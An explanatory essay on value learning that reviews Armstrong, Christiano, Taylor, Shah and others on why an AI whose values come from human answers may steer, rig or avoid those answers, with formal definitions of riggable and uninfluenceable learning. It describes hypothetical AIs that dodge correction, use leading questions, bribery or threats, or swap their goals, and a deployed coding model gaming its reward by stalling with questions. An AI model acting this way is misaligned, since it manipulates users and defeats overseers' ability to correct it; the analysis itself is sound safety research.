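On Arbital, a website for explanatory articles, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a delivery robot with the same fault. The robot assigns a 60% probability to the user wanting a parcel delivered to their home and 40% to their office. One route to the home passes the restaurant where the user is having lunch, and the user could correct the robot there. Under the function that favours home delivery, a trip that avoids the user is certain to score 1, while a trip past the restaurant scores 0.6 on average because the user may redirect the parcel to the office. The robot will therefore accept a long detour to avoid the user.

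The remedy is to let the correctness of a function depend on the world the AI ends up in, including any answer it receives there. The AI then chooses

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_w P(w \mid e, a) \sum_u u(w)\, P(C(u) \mid w)$$

where *e* is the evidence so far, *w* runs over the possible worlds, *u* runs over the candidate functions, and *C*(*u*) means that *u* is the correct one. In a world where the programmer says "cake", one cake now counts as 1. In a world where the programmer says "death", three deaths count as 3. Asking is worth (1 + 3) / 2 = 2, and not asking is still worth 1.5, so the AI asks. Christiano suggests a similar repair for the robot. He also offers an alternative, which is for the robot to learn what people think of its methods, since it could easily predict that the user would object to the detour.

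The repaired AI still has a motive to avoid an answer that it can predict. If it predicts that the programmer will say "cake", asking is worth 1 and not asking is worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask. This happens because the AI updates its probabilities only when it hears the answer, not when it predicts it. Armstrong calls this the sophisticated problem. The AI can also have a motive to seek an answer. If it could bake three cakes or cause one death, hearing "cake" would be worth 3 and not asking would be worth 1.5, so it would give up as much as 1.5 to get someone to say "cake".

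One reader found this puzzling, since an AI that knows the programmer would say "cake" seems to have all the evidence it needs. The reader and Armstrong were using different definitions of a world. In Armstrong's example, a world contains only what actually happens, so if the AI never asks, there is no answer for it to obey. The reader was used to worlds that also specify what would happen under each of the AI's possible strategies. On that definition, "the programmer would say cake" is already a fact about the world, and the problem seems to go away.

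### Choosing whom to ask, and how

In 2016, Armstrong described a version that gives the AI far more control. The AI can put its question to a Happy Harry, who will say "cake", or a Gory Gertrude, who will say "death". There are 100 Harrys and one Gertrude, but the AI must also produce the next generation of 1,000 people before it asks, and it can make any proportion of them Gertrudes. It can also ask nobody, or remove its own learning process.

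If the AI can cause three deaths or bake one cake, and can choose whom to ask, it asks Gertrude and scores 3. Requiring it to ask someone at random would reduce its expected score to about 1.02 with the existing 101 people, but the AI could first create 1,000 Gertrudes. A randomly chosen person would then say "death" about 91% of the time, and the expected score would be 2.82. Armstrong set up the example so that no choice is the clear default. Real systems face a milder form of this difficulty, because any question has to go to a particular person at a particular time and in particular words.

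A capable AI could shape people's answers in many ways besides asking leading questions. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, notes that it could wait to ask its questions until people were tired, or especially alert. It could use ambiguous language, or use a term slightly differently from the person answering. If it generalises from simple examples, it could choose ones that generalise in the direction it favours. For instance, people react differently to pulling a lever that diverts a train onto someone and to pushing someone in front of the train, although the two cases are formally similar. The AI could also bribe or threaten people, or take over the communication channel and send itself the answers. *Rigged reward learning* describes a household robot with a switch that tells it whether to tidy or cook. Cooking gives a higher expected reward, so the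 robot may set the switch to "cook" itself.

There is some evidence that current AI interviewers can avoid leading questions. *SparkMe* (2026) describes these as questions that steer a response by introducing new content, building in an assumption or implicitly judging an answer. A language model graded the questions that two AI interviewers asked in the paper's user study, using a three-point scale where 3 is best. The interviewers averaged 2.96 and 2.97, and only five questions received the lowest grade. These interviewers had no stake in what people said, though, so the result is a useful baseline but weak evidence about an AI that scores more for one answer than another.

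Even an AI with such a stake might not act on it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) informally defines a system as having an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases its reward during training. Under a more formal definition, the incentive exists if there is a path from the AI's actions to its reward that passes through the person's answers. The paper stresses that a system will not necessarily respond to an incentive, because it may never discover the behaviour or its training may not have made it maximise the reward consistently. The inequality describes what would benefit the AI, but predicting what a particular AI will do also requires evidence that it can discover the beneficial behaviour.

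### Learning on the job

None of this would be possible if the designers collected all the answers before setting the AI to work. Christiano notes that many systems can separate the two phases, with an expert demonstrating a task before the AI performs it. But an AI that asks people when it is unsure has to mix learning with acting. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) describes the person's feedback in that case as "an optimisation *target*".

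Armstrong adds that the AI must start with some values, because without any it would have no motive to do anything, including learn the right ones. Most values give an AI a reason to resist having them replaced. An AI that updates its values while it works has many opportunities to resist.

At least one commercial system already learns this way. The software company Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours. As Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, part of the model's reward came from the edits it made to users' code. The model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Without intervention, it would have edited less and less. The engineers noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

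Composer therefore shows that a deployed model can learn to use questions to protect its score. Its questions put off a penalty, but there is no sign that they changed what users wanted. Jackson and colleagues are fairly optimistic about such failures. They argue that real users are less forgiving than a simulation because they are trying to get things done, so each attempt to cheat becomes a kind of bug report. That works when the user ends up with bad code, but it would work less well against a successful leading question, because the user would get what she had said she wanted.

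The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton have proposed going further, by having users' reports of their satisfaction continually adjust a future AI agent's reward function as it learns. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, thinks the plan would fail. Designers now deal with bad behaviour much as Cursor did, by watching the agent and then editing its reward or its training. Byrnes expects this to work for some time, but to fail once an agent can plan around the edit as it would around any other obstacle.

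### The seductive question

The AI in these examples takes an answer as settling its objective. An AI that infers people's values by fitting a model to their behaviour can end up acting in the same way. In Armstrong's overfitting problem, a seductive question gets the answer "death" and a dull one gets "cake". If the AI assumes that people are rational, no simple reward function explains both answers, but a slightly more complicated one does:

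$$R = \begin{cases} \text{number of deaths} & \text{if someone asks the seductive question} \\ \text{number of cakes} & \text{if someone asks the dull question} \end{cases}$$

This function treats an effect of wording as a preference. It also predicts people's answers perfectly, so more of the same answers will never be evidence against it. If the AI can either cause three deaths or bake one cake, it scores 3 by asking the seductive question and causing the deaths, and 1 by asking the dull question and baking the cake.

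The designers might tell the AI to ignore the effects of its own questions. Armstrong replies that a spoken question is a vibration in the air, and that a reward function can just as well refer to that vibration, as if people preferred death in worlds where the air had moved in a certain way. To avoid this mistake, the AI would have to know that people are irrational and recognise this case as an example. It would also need sound principles for deciding what to ask instead.

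Mindermann and Armstrong give a formal version in an appendix to their paper on irrational agents. They divide possible situations into those where the AI has left the person alone and those where it has overridden her preferences, by whatever means. She follows her usual policy in the first group and a different policy in the second. One explanation is that the AI has forced her to act against a reward function that never changed. Another is that she is rational throughout and has a "twisted" reward function, which is her usual one until the AI intervenes and a new one afterwards. Both explanations fit everything she does, so the AI needs an outside assumption to choose between them, as with Nora's alarm.

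### What an AI without the motive would look like

Armstrong's 2015 paper proposes three conditions to prevent what he calls "motivated value selection", in which an AI manipulates the process by which it acquires its values. The first is that the AI judge its future actions by the values it will have then, which solves the naive problem. The second, which he calls conservation of expected ethics, is that no action may change the probability the AI expects to give any candidate function. For example, asking the programmer may move the probability of the cake function from 0.5 to 0 or 1, but the AI must consider those two results equally likely. The third extends this to probabilities that depend on some further fact, such as which option is easier. Without it, the AI can still have a reason to avoid learning how its values relate to the facts.

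An AI that met these conditions wouldn't avoid learning about its values as long as learning took no time or resources. It would seek such information only to make better decisions. If it couldn't affect the world, it wouldn't care whether its values changed.

The conditions rule out rewarding an AI simply for learning its values, though designers might reasonably want to do this, especially at first. An AI rewarded this way would have a reason to avoid anyone likely to contradict what it had already heard, because the contradiction would make it "unlearn" something. Armstrong thinks this trade-off could be acceptable if the designers can calculate its effect.

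He also concedes that he doesn't know how to build an AI that satisfies all three conditions, and that the third may be too strong to be useful. The paper therefore turns to a different design, which makes the AI indifferent to changes in its values.

### The Bayesian objection

In *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016), Armstrong argued that assistance games (also known as CIRL) have the same problem. If the AI models the person as perfectly rational and can predict and manipulate her, it can force her to confirm whichever reward function is easiest to maximise. Christiano objected in the comments that he could not construct a single Bayesian agent that would do this.

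A Bayesian AI treats a person's answers as evidence of her preferences, which are already fixed when it takes its first action, so it can't change them. Suppose the AI can make her say "death". If its model includes this influence, it learns nothing about her preferences from an answer it caused, so it has no reason to cause one. If its model leaves out this influence, it would believe her, but it wouldn't try to change her answer because it wouldn't expect its actions to affect what she says.

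In the earlier example, suppose the AI believes there is a 90% chance that the person values cake and a 10% chance that she values death. She answers the plain question truthfully, but answers "death" to the leading one 80% of the time, whatever she values. The AI learns which function is correct from her answer to the plain question, so that question is still worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. It learns nothing about her values from her answer to the leading question, so it bakes a cake. The leading question is therefore worth 0.9, down from 2.6 when the answer defined her values. The AI now prefers the plain question, which is worth 0.3 more.

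Christiano could see only two ways the incentive could arise. The designers might specify directly how the AI should update on what people say, without modelling why they say it, or they might make people's values depend on the AI's actions. He doubted that anyone would do either. Designers who define people's values by their answers do both, so his objection supports the claim that the resulting AI has the incentive. It is an objection to Armstrong's argument only where Armstrong extends the claim to AIs that treat answers as evidence of people's values.

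Armstrong agreed that an AI has no such motive if values are fixed before it acts. But he said that most proposals for value learning didn't meet this condition, and that he hadn't seen a decent Bayesian one. He also argued that a Bayesian AI with a bad model of people would behave in much the same way. Suppose someone points a gun at a woman and orders her to report that she is perfectly happy. An AI whose model assumes that people are always rational would conclude that she enjoys being threatened, instead of the sensible conclusion that she is lying.

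Jessica Taylor, another researcher in the discussion, tested the claim with numbers. An AI thinks there is a 40% chance that a man likes heroin. Giving it to him is worth 5 if he does and −5 if he doesn't, and he reports his preference correctly 80% of the time. The expected value of giving him heroin is 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1. The AI would learn just as much from his report without the heroin, so it doesn't give him any. It wrongly predicts that he would probably still say he disliked heroin after taking it.

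Taylor concluded that Armstrong must be imagining an AI with two models. The first predicts what the man will say, and it correctly predicts that he will ask for more heroin once he has had some. The second interprets what he says, and it treats his reports as 80% reliable whatever the AI has done. After he says he likes heroin, the second model raises the probability that he does from 0.40 to 0.73. The AI foresees this using the first model and values giving him heroin at 0.73 × 5 − 0.27 × 5, or about 2.3, so it gives him the drug. Taylor and Christiano both found this design strange. Christiano asked why anyone would use a second model when a single one could treat the man's values as an unknown cause of what he says.

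Armstrong said he meant something different. His AI correctly predicts that the man will want more heroin if someone forces it on him. Because it also assumes that he is rational, it concludes that his liking for heroin depends on someone forcing it on him, or on some unrelated event that happens only when someone does. This is another example of the seductive question. The AI has one consistent view of the man and doesn't have to deceive any part of itself.

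The two sides came closer in 2020, when Armstrong replied in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* to a similar objection from Rohin Shah. Armstrong pointed out that "maximise cake if the person says cake, and deaths if she says death" is a single, fixed reward function. An AI that is certain of it will push her towards the answer that is easier to satisfy, without breaking any rule of probability. Designers can't exclude all functions of this form, because some are legitimate. If a patient would benefit from an operation but must consent first, the value of operating depends on what she says, and an AI pursuing the best outcome will try to persuade her.

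Shah agreed that such functions could lead to bad behaviour and that assuming people are rational was probably unsafe. He claimed only that an AI that plays an assistance game optimally won't rig what it learns, relative to the probabilities it started with. If those probabilities are bad, the AI may still do harm, but for a different reason. Armstrong accepted this but warned that some procedures only look Bayesian. For example, an AI that starts at 50–50 on cake and death and updates "according to what the programmer says" seems to have a prior and a rule for revising it, but it can rig the result completely.

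The dispute therefore depends on whether designers can write one model that both predicts people's answers correctly, including answers an AI has manipulated, and traces them to values the AI's actions can't change. If they can, Christiano is right that the incentive disappears. But he doubted that anyone could construct such a model. It would have to separate preferences from the effects of pressure and wording, which requires the same outside knowledge that an AI needs to interpret Nora's behaviour.

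More recent work shows how well the Bayesian approach can work when its assumptions hold. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft without telling it which of more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible designs the person had in mind. With a simulated partner, the assistant did about 27% of the building, and the partner needed 158 building actions instead of 200. It also reduced the work of real players. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive, but they add that the method needs an accurate model of how people behave. In their game, the player has a design in mind before building starts, and the assistant would gain nothing by changing the player's mind. But people who have never ranked a free press against national security have no existing ranking for an AI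 to discover.

### When learning is easier than shaping

Armstrong expected an AI to find it much easier to manipulate answers than to satisfy them as they stood. The inequality gives no general reason to expect this. When answers define values, the plain question is the better choice if the wording barely affects the answer, if the AI can satisfy either answer about equally well, or if shaping the answer takes a lot of effort.

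The effect of wording is often small. The survey research on question order found only occasional effects, and a person with firm views may give the same answer however the AI asks. But survey researchers mostly tested a few versions of each question and weren't looking for the one that changed answers most. An AI that can try thousands of wordings needs to find only one that works. In the cake-and-death example, even a question that raised the probability of "death" from 10% to 15% would be worth an extra 0.1.

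Greater ability could increase or decrease the difference between the scores. An AI that learned to bake three cakes would have no reason to prefer "death", while one that learned to cause thirty deaths would have a much stronger reason than before. A more capable AI will probably also be better at persuasion, so its incentive to manipulate depends on whether it gets better at satisfying the harder answers as quickly as it gets better at avoiding them.

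How much an AI loses by shaping the answers depends largely on whether people notice. If they do, they may ask again, reject the result or turn the AI off. Designers could also add a penalty for leading questions, and in the example any penalty above 1.4 would be enough. But they would need a way to recognise leading questions, and in his abstract model of human preferences, Armstrong had to rely on examples of fair and unfair conversations for this.

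The incentive to shape an answer also grows with the number of decisions that depend on it. If the AI asks about cake and death once and then acts on the answer a thousand times, the leading question gains it an extra 1,400 for no more effort. If it has to ask again before each decision, it must repeat the effort for each gain of 1.4. The incentive is therefore strongest when one answer settles a person's values for good.

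Sometimes an AI can shape the answers with no extra effort. Suppose the AI that controls Nora's alarm can satisfy "sleep" by doing nothing, whereas "the run" requires it to get her out of bed. Nora answers "sleep" at six in the morning and "the run" at ten in the evening. The AI has to ask at some time, and asking in the morning is no harder than asking in the evening, so it can get the easier answer just by asking at six.

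## Learning processes that can and cannot be steered

An AI that chooses six in the morning to ask Nora about her run tells no lies and breaks no instruction. Its designers told it to adopt her answer and let it choose when to ask. Armstrong worked with three researchers at the AI company DeepMind, Jan Leike, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg, on a mathematical test for whether a learning rule allows this kind of steering. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* presents the theory, which centres on two properties called unriggability and uninfluenceability. Whether a rule has these properties depends on both the rule and what the AI believes about the world.

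### Histories, environments and learning processes

The theory divides the AI's existence into a fixed number of turns, *n*. In each turn, the AI takes an action and receives an observation. A history lists everything it has done and observed so far. Turn *m* adds an action, *a*<sub>m</sub>, and an observation, *o*<sub>m</sub>, to the history before it:

$$h_m = h_{m-1}\,a_m\,o_m$$

A history that covers all *n* turns is complete. The AI's policy, π, gives the probability of each action after each history. The environment, μ, gives the probability of each observation after each history and action. The AI doesn't know which environment it is in, so it starts with a prior, ξ, which assigns a probability to every environment it considers possible. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and *P*(μ | *h*<sub>m</sub>, ξ) is the probability it gives μ after the history *h*<sub>m</sub>.

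A reward function, *R*, assigns a number to each complete history. A learning process, ρ, takes a complete history and returns a probability for each reward function, written *P*(*R* | *h*<sub>n</sub>, ρ). This definition is loose enough to cover both an AI that infers a person's values from years of conversation and one that writes a convenient reward function on the ground and then reads it. In *Learning and manipulating learning*, the 2020 post announcing the paper, Armstrong says it might make more sense to reserve the word "learning" for better-behaved rules. He kept the broad usage because people commonly describe a rule like "ask your programmer" as learning.

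In the paper's main example, a child choosing between two careers asks one parent for advice. He asks either his mother (M) or his father (F), once, and hears "banker" (B) or "doctor" (D), so the four complete histories are MB, MD, FB and FD. The answer determines his reward function, which is *R*<sub>B</sub> after "banker" and *R*<sub>D</sub> after "doctor". Success as a banker comes more easily, so *R*<sub>B</sub> gives 10 to every history and *R*<sub>D</sub> gives 1. The four possible environments differ in what each parent would say. In μ<sub>BD</sub>, for instance, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor".

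The child chooses the policy with the highest expected reward, as scored by the function he ends up with:

$$V(\pi) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi, \xi) \sum_{R} P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\, R(h_n)$$

His policy matters twice here, because it affects both what happens and which function scores it.

### Looking at a coin and turning it over

Before you look at a tossed coin, you give heads a probability of 0.5. Afterwards the probability will be 0 or 1, but since you consider those results equally likely, the value you expect is still 0.5. The same holds for any hypothesis *H* and any observation that will turn out to be either *o* or not *o*:

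$$P(H \mid o)\,P(o) + P(H \mid \neg o)\,P(\neg o) = P(H)$$

Armstrong takes this rule's name, conservation of expected evidence, from a LessWrong post. He compares the rule to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's principle that, roughly, anyone who knows what her future probabilities will be should adopt them now.

Armstrong's announcement applies the rule to values. Suppose someone has tossed a coin, and an AI will pursue one reward function if the coin shows heads and another if it shows tails. Until the AI looks at the coin, it gives each function a 50% chance. Looking makes it certain of its reward function without favouring either one. But if the AI can also turn the coin over, it can make heads certain whenever it likes. It then chooses its own values, and expected evidence is no longer conserved.

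The update rule looks the same whether or not the AI can touch the coin. In both cases, the AI first gives heads a probability of 0.5 and then believes what it last saw. We can therefore tell whether an AI can steer a learning process only if we know what its actions do.

A careful learning procedure can be easier to steer than a hasty one. *Learning and manipulating learning* uses the puzzle of two guards, one who lies and one who tells the truth. An AI is trying to learn whether humans prefer cake or death. Under the hasty procedure, it immediately asks a guard at random and adopts the answer. Under the careful procedure, it investigates until it is 99% sure which guard is truthful, and then asks that one.

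Suppose the AI is following the careful rule and is 98% sure that the guard in red is truthful. It expects him to say "cake", but death would be much easier to maximise. A little more evidence would commit it to maximising cake, so it has a reason to stop investigating. If it is powerful enough, it can instead take control of the guard, make him say "death" and only then finish its investigation. The hasty rule gives the AI no time to do this, but may well make it adopt the liar's answer. An AI may therefore still learn the wrong values from a rule it can't steer.

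### Two definitions

To state the first property, Armstrong and his co-authors use the average of the reward functions that the AI might have after a complete history, weighted by their probabilities:

$$e_\rho(h_n) = \sum_R P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\, R$$

This average is itself a reward function. If the child is undecided, it gives each history the mean of what *R*<sub>B</sub> and *R*<sub>D</sub> would give it. A learning process is unriggable for a prior ξ if, after any history *h*<sub>m</sub>, the expected value of this average,

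$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h_n),$$

is the same for every policy π. In other words, the AI's actions can make it more or less certain about its values, but it can't expect them to move its values in a particular direction. If it can, the process is riggable.

A process is uninfluenceable if the AI learns its values only by learning facts about its environment. Formally, there must be some rule η that gives the probability of each reward function in each environment, and the AI must reach its conclusions through that rule:

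$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi)$$

The AI's actions can help it learn which environment it is in, but they can't change which one it is in. Christiano's Bayesian objection assumed something like this. A commenter on Armstrong's earlier post *Uninfluenceable agents* expected optimists about value learning, such as Russell, to reply that a learning process should obviously work this way.

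### The same child with three different priors

The child's rule is to adopt whichever career the parent names. Whether he can steer the result depends on what he expects his parents to say.

| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Expected reward from asking the mother | Expected reward from asking the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
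| The parents agree: μ<sub>BB</sub> or μ<sub>DD</sub>, equally likely | 50% | 50% | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four environments are equally likely | 50% | 50% | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| μ<sub>BD</sub> for certain | 100% | 0% | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

If the parents agree, the rule η makes *R*<sub>B</sub> correct in μ<sub>BB</sub> and *R*<sub>D</sub> correct in μ<sub>DD</sub>. The child can learn which of these environments he is in by asking either parent.

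If all four environments are equally likely, he still can't favour a career by choosing whom to ask, because each parent is as likely to say "banker" as "doctor". But no rule η matches what he learns. Suppose he asks his mother and she says "banker". The environments μ<sub>BB</sub> and μ<sub>BD</sub> are now equally likely, and he is certain of *R*<sub>B</sub>, so *R*<sub>B</sub> must certainly be correct in μ<sub>BD</sub>. Now suppose he asks his father instead and hears "doctor". The remaining environments are μ<sub>DD</sub> and μ<sub>BD</sub>, and he is certain of *R*<sub>D</sub>, so *R*<sub>D</sub> must certainly be correct in μ<sub>BD</sub>, which contradicts the first case. When his parents disagree, his choice of parent determines his values, even though he can't predict which career it will favour.

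If the child knows he is in μ<sub>BD</sub>, he isn't learning anything. He chooses a career by choosing a parent, and since banking is worth 10 and medicine 1, he asks his mother. The AI that controls Nora's alarm is in the same position once it knows that she answers "the run" in the evening and "sleep" in the morning.

### How the two properties are related

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and this follows from conservation of expected evidence. Whatever policy the AI adopts, the probability it expects to give an environment later equals the probability it gives that environment now. If η alone connects environments to reward functions, the average reward function it expects is

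$$\sum_\mu P(\mu \mid h_m, \xi) \sum_R P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, R$$

The policy π doesn't appear in this expression, so the AI can't use its actions to change the result.

The converse fails for the child who considers all four environments equally likely, but a weaker version is true. For any unriggable process, Armstrong and his co-authors construct an uninfluenceable one, with a new prior over a large enough set of environments. The AI assigns every observation the same probability as before, and every complete history leads to the same average reward function. Expected reward depends only on these two things, so the best policy is also the same.

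Armstrong's 2021 post *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* uses a ghost story to show how this is possible. A ghost has an opinion about the child's career and possesses whichever parent the child asks. The ghost is equally likely to favour either career, so the child has a 50% chance of hearing "banker" from either parent, just as before. But the answer now depends only on the ghost's opinion, which is a fact about the world. Because the child asks only once, he cannot tell from anything he observes whether he lives with a ghost or with two parents who sometimes disagree.

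The general proof doesn't need the ghost, but it uses some strange reward functions. It keeps the child's four environments and assigns 1.5*R*<sub>B</sub> − 0.5*R*<sub>D</sub> to μ<sub>BB</sub> and an even mixture of *R*<sub>B</sub> and *R*<sub>D</sub> to μ<sub>BD</sub>. These functions give 14.5 and 5.5. After the mother says "banker", the two environments are equally likely, so the average is 10, which is what *R*<sub>B</sub> gives. The equivalence therefore concerns averages and doesn't imply that anyone in μ<sub>BB</sub> holds the values assigned there.

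Armstrong's 2021 post adds that a process that is unriggable but influenceable relies on a coincidence, since μ<sub>BD</sub> and μ<sub>DB</sub> must be equally likely, and new information will usually make one more likely than the other. Suppose the child finds his father's diary and now thinks there is an 80% chance that his father would say "doctor". Asking his father is then worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8, while asking his mother is still worth 5.5, so he asks his mother. If he found the ghost's diary instead, his expectations about both parents would change together and he would still have no reason to prefer either.

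### Giving up reward for certain

When a process is riggable, the AI may give up reward to influence it. Suppose the child is sure that he is in μ<sub>BD</sub>, and that asking his mother loses him 1 point whichever career he ends up with. If he asks her, he becomes a banker and scores 10 − 1 = 9. If he asks his father, he becomes a doctor and scores 1. He therefore asks his mother, although both reward functions give a higher score for asking his father. *R*<sub>B</sub> gives 10 for asking his father and 9 for asking his mother, while *R*<sub>D</sub> gives 1 and 0.

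*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* uses the term "sacrificing reward with certainty" for when an AI follows one policy even though another is sure to score higher under every reward function it might learn.

An AI that maximises expected reward and has an unriggable process never chooses a policy that is sure to do worse than another under every reward function. For each function, we can choose a number below anything the better policy could score and above anything the worse policy could score. Since the process is unriggable, both policies lead to the same average reward function, and so to the same average of the chosen numbers. The better policy's expected reward is above that average and the worse policy's is below it, so the AI chooses the better policy.

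Not all riggable processes lead to such sacrifices, but the paper proves that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions makes the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces the reward functions but keeps the rule that selects among them. It must also preserve averages, so an even mixture of two functions becomes an even mixture of their replacements.

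The proof finds a point where two actions lead to different average reward functions, and then chooses the rewards to exploit the difference. Applied to the child in μ<sub>BD</sub>, it gives these numbers:

| Function after relabelling | If the child asks the mother | If the child asks the father |
|---|---|---|
| Banker | 1 | 2 |
| Doctor | −1 | 0 |

Asking the father scores 1 point higher than asking the mother under both functions. But asking the mother leads to the banker function and a score of 1, while asking the father leads to the doctor function and a score of 0, so the child asks his mother. No relabelling can make an unriggable process lead to such a choice, because the relabelled process is still unriggable.

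The theorem does not show how often such sacrifices would happen with the rewards designers actually use. In the cake-and-death inequality, the AI's gain from a leading question was the change in the probability of "death" multiplied by the difference between the two scores. A process can be riggable even if that difference is zero. Suppose the child in μ<sub>BD</sub> chooses a job after asking, and can score 10 either by working as a banker under *R*<sub>B</sub> or by working as a doctor under *R*<sub>D</sub>. His choice of parent still steers the process, because the two functions reward different things, but he has no reason to prefer either parent. Designers cannot rely on the scores staying equal, however, because they can change as the AI gains new abilities.

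### An AI that wants its goal inverted

An unriggable learning process can still be manipulated, as the paper shows with a game of chess. A coin toss decides which side the AI plays. On heads, the AI plays white and its reward function gives 1 when white wins. On tails, the AI plays black and its reward function gives 1 when white doesn't win. Before the toss, the AI can swap the reward functions without swapping the sides.

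The AI has a 50% chance of ending up with each function whether or not it makes the swap, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap, the AI scores by losing, which is much easier than winning against a competent opponent. It therefore makes the swap and tries to lose, although its designers wanted it to play chess to win.

The theorem on averages implies that even this process has an uninfluenceable equivalent, which involves two possible environments. In the first, the coin lands heads if the AI leaves its goal alone and tails if it makes the swap, and the AI is rewarded for a white win either way. In the second, the coin does the opposite, and the AI is always rewarded when white doesn't win. If the AI considers the two environments equally likely, it expects the same observations as before, and its goal depends only on which environment it is in. It still makes the swap, because it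 then plays the side it wants to lose.

Nobody would believe that the swap affects the coin. *Learning and manipulating learning* warns that the equivalence may require "impossible" environments, and this seems to be an example. So calling a process uninfluenceable means little unless the prior is believable.

The swap leaves the probability of each goal unchanged but reverses which side the AI plays under each goal. Armstrong had found the same weakness in an earlier puzzle, which he called the ultra-sophisticated cake-or-death problem. In the version he later published, the AI is undecided between cake and death. It can make three of one but only one of the other, and it will learn which is easier before it has to act. It expects to make three of the easier one, which is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

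Suppose a reliable source is about to tell the AI that "the moral value is the hard one". Once the AI hears this and learns which option is hard, it will make one of that option and score 1, so it has an incentive not to listen. If it expected to hear that the easy option was moral, it could score 3 and would have a strong incentive to ask. Neither statement changes the probabilities of cake and death, which stay at 0.5 each, so a rule that conserves only those probabilities doesn't remove these incentives.

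This is why the third condition in Armstrong's 2015 paper conserves the probabilities given any fact *h*, such as "death is easy":

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(C(u) \mid h, a)\big] = P(C(u) \mid h)$$

Here *C*(*u*) means that *u* is the correct function, and the equation must hold for every function *u* and every action *a*. If the AI knows it would be told that the hard option is moral, it must already reject death when death is easy, so it gains nothing by refusing to listen. The condition also rules out the chess swap because, given that the coin lands heads, the swap changes the probability that the AI wants white to win from 1 to 0. Armstrong says the condition may need to be restricted to certain facts.

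When Armstrong first posted the puzzle, several readers doubted that the extra condition was needed. One argued that ordinary conservation of expected evidence already covered the case. Bad news lowers the reward an agent expects, but that doesn't normally give it a reason to avoid the news. Another thought that a confident prediction of moral advice should already count as moral evidence.

Armstrong replied with the example of a child for whom taking a cookie becomes wrong only when his mother says so. The child knows she would say it is wrong, so he takes the cookie without asking. Armstrong agreed that this is a stupid way to reason, but said that designers who want to avoid it have to build in the conservation rule.

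I think the disagreement disappears once we specify how the AI assigns its probabilities.

An ordinary Bayesian AI has a single set of probabilities covering both which option is moral and which is easy. If it thinks the source is equally likely to call the easy option or the hard one moral, it expects to score (3 + 1) / 2 = 2 by listening and 1.5 by not listening. If it trusts the source and is sure the source will name the hard option, it already believes that option is moral, so it expects to score 1 whether it listens or not. The readers were right about this kind of AI, but Armstrong was right about an AI whose values change only when someone tells it something, as happens when answers define values.

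### An AI that counts smiles

A commenter, almost certainly Koen Holtman, later raised a more basic objection under the announcement post. The commenter cites *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) and *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), both by Holtman, as their own work.

Holtman imagines a reward function *R*<sub>s</sub> that measures how much the AI's human teacher smiles. The learning process gives this function a probability of 1 after every possible history:

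$$P(R_s \mid h_n, \rho) = 1 \quad \text{for all } h_n$$

Nothing the AI does can change its reward function, so the process is both unriggable and uninfluenceable, but the AI still has a strong reason to inject the teacher with a drug that causes smiling. Hibbard's proposal to maximise recognised happiness had the same flaw. Holtman still considers uninfluenceability potentially useful, but he thinks this mathematical approach probably won't work without further constraints. He suggests modelling the teacher's state of mind separately from the rest of the environment.

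The example is correct, and a similar one works for any riggable process. Suppose the child who knows that he is in μ<sub>BD</sub> has a single fixed reward function that is worth 10 if the parent he asks says "banker" and 1 if the parent says "doctor". He has nothing left to learn, so his process is uninfluenceable, but he still asks his mother. Armstrong raised this kind of function in his exchange with Shah. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* acknowledges in a footnote that one can't tell from such a combined function whether the process behind it was riggable. For that reason, the paper judges learning processes and not the behaviour they produce.

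With an uninfluenceable process, the AI therefore has no reason to try to change which reward function it ends up with. It may still have a reason to change what people say or feel, if its reward function refers to those things.

Tom Everitt and colleagues close part of this gap in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They consider an AI that treats what people tell it as evidence about a fixed reward function. They assume that the reward doesn't depend on this information, and that the information doesn't affect the rest of the world or reveal anything except the reward function. Under these conditions, the AI's only reason to influence the information is to make it more informative. The smile counter is scored on the teacher's smiles rather than learning from them, and an AI with answer-defined values is scored on the answers, so neither meets the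 conditions.

Even an AI that meets them may behave badly. Everitt and colleagues point out that it could forcibly interrogate someone to learn more about her preferences, or use other undesirable means to learn faster. Like Christiano's Bayesian AI, it also needs a correct account of how people's values produce what they say. If the designers get this wrong, the AI may ignore a correction it should have accepted.

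Armstrong's *Heroin model*, which formalises the example he had discussed with Taylor, describes an AI whose prior wrongly treats the man's preferences as a historical fact that it can't change. According to that prior, the AI is only learning his preferences, but according to a correct model, it is changing them to make them easier to satisfy. In this example, making the AI better at predicting what he will do makes its behaviour worse.

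A small change in what an AI can do may also make a safe process riggable. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that gives people access to the private part of a forum if they know the password. At first the bot only checks what they type, but later it can also message them to ask for the password. It is rewarded when they enter the password correctly, so if its messages can contain anything, it has an incentive to tell them the password in the message that asks for it.

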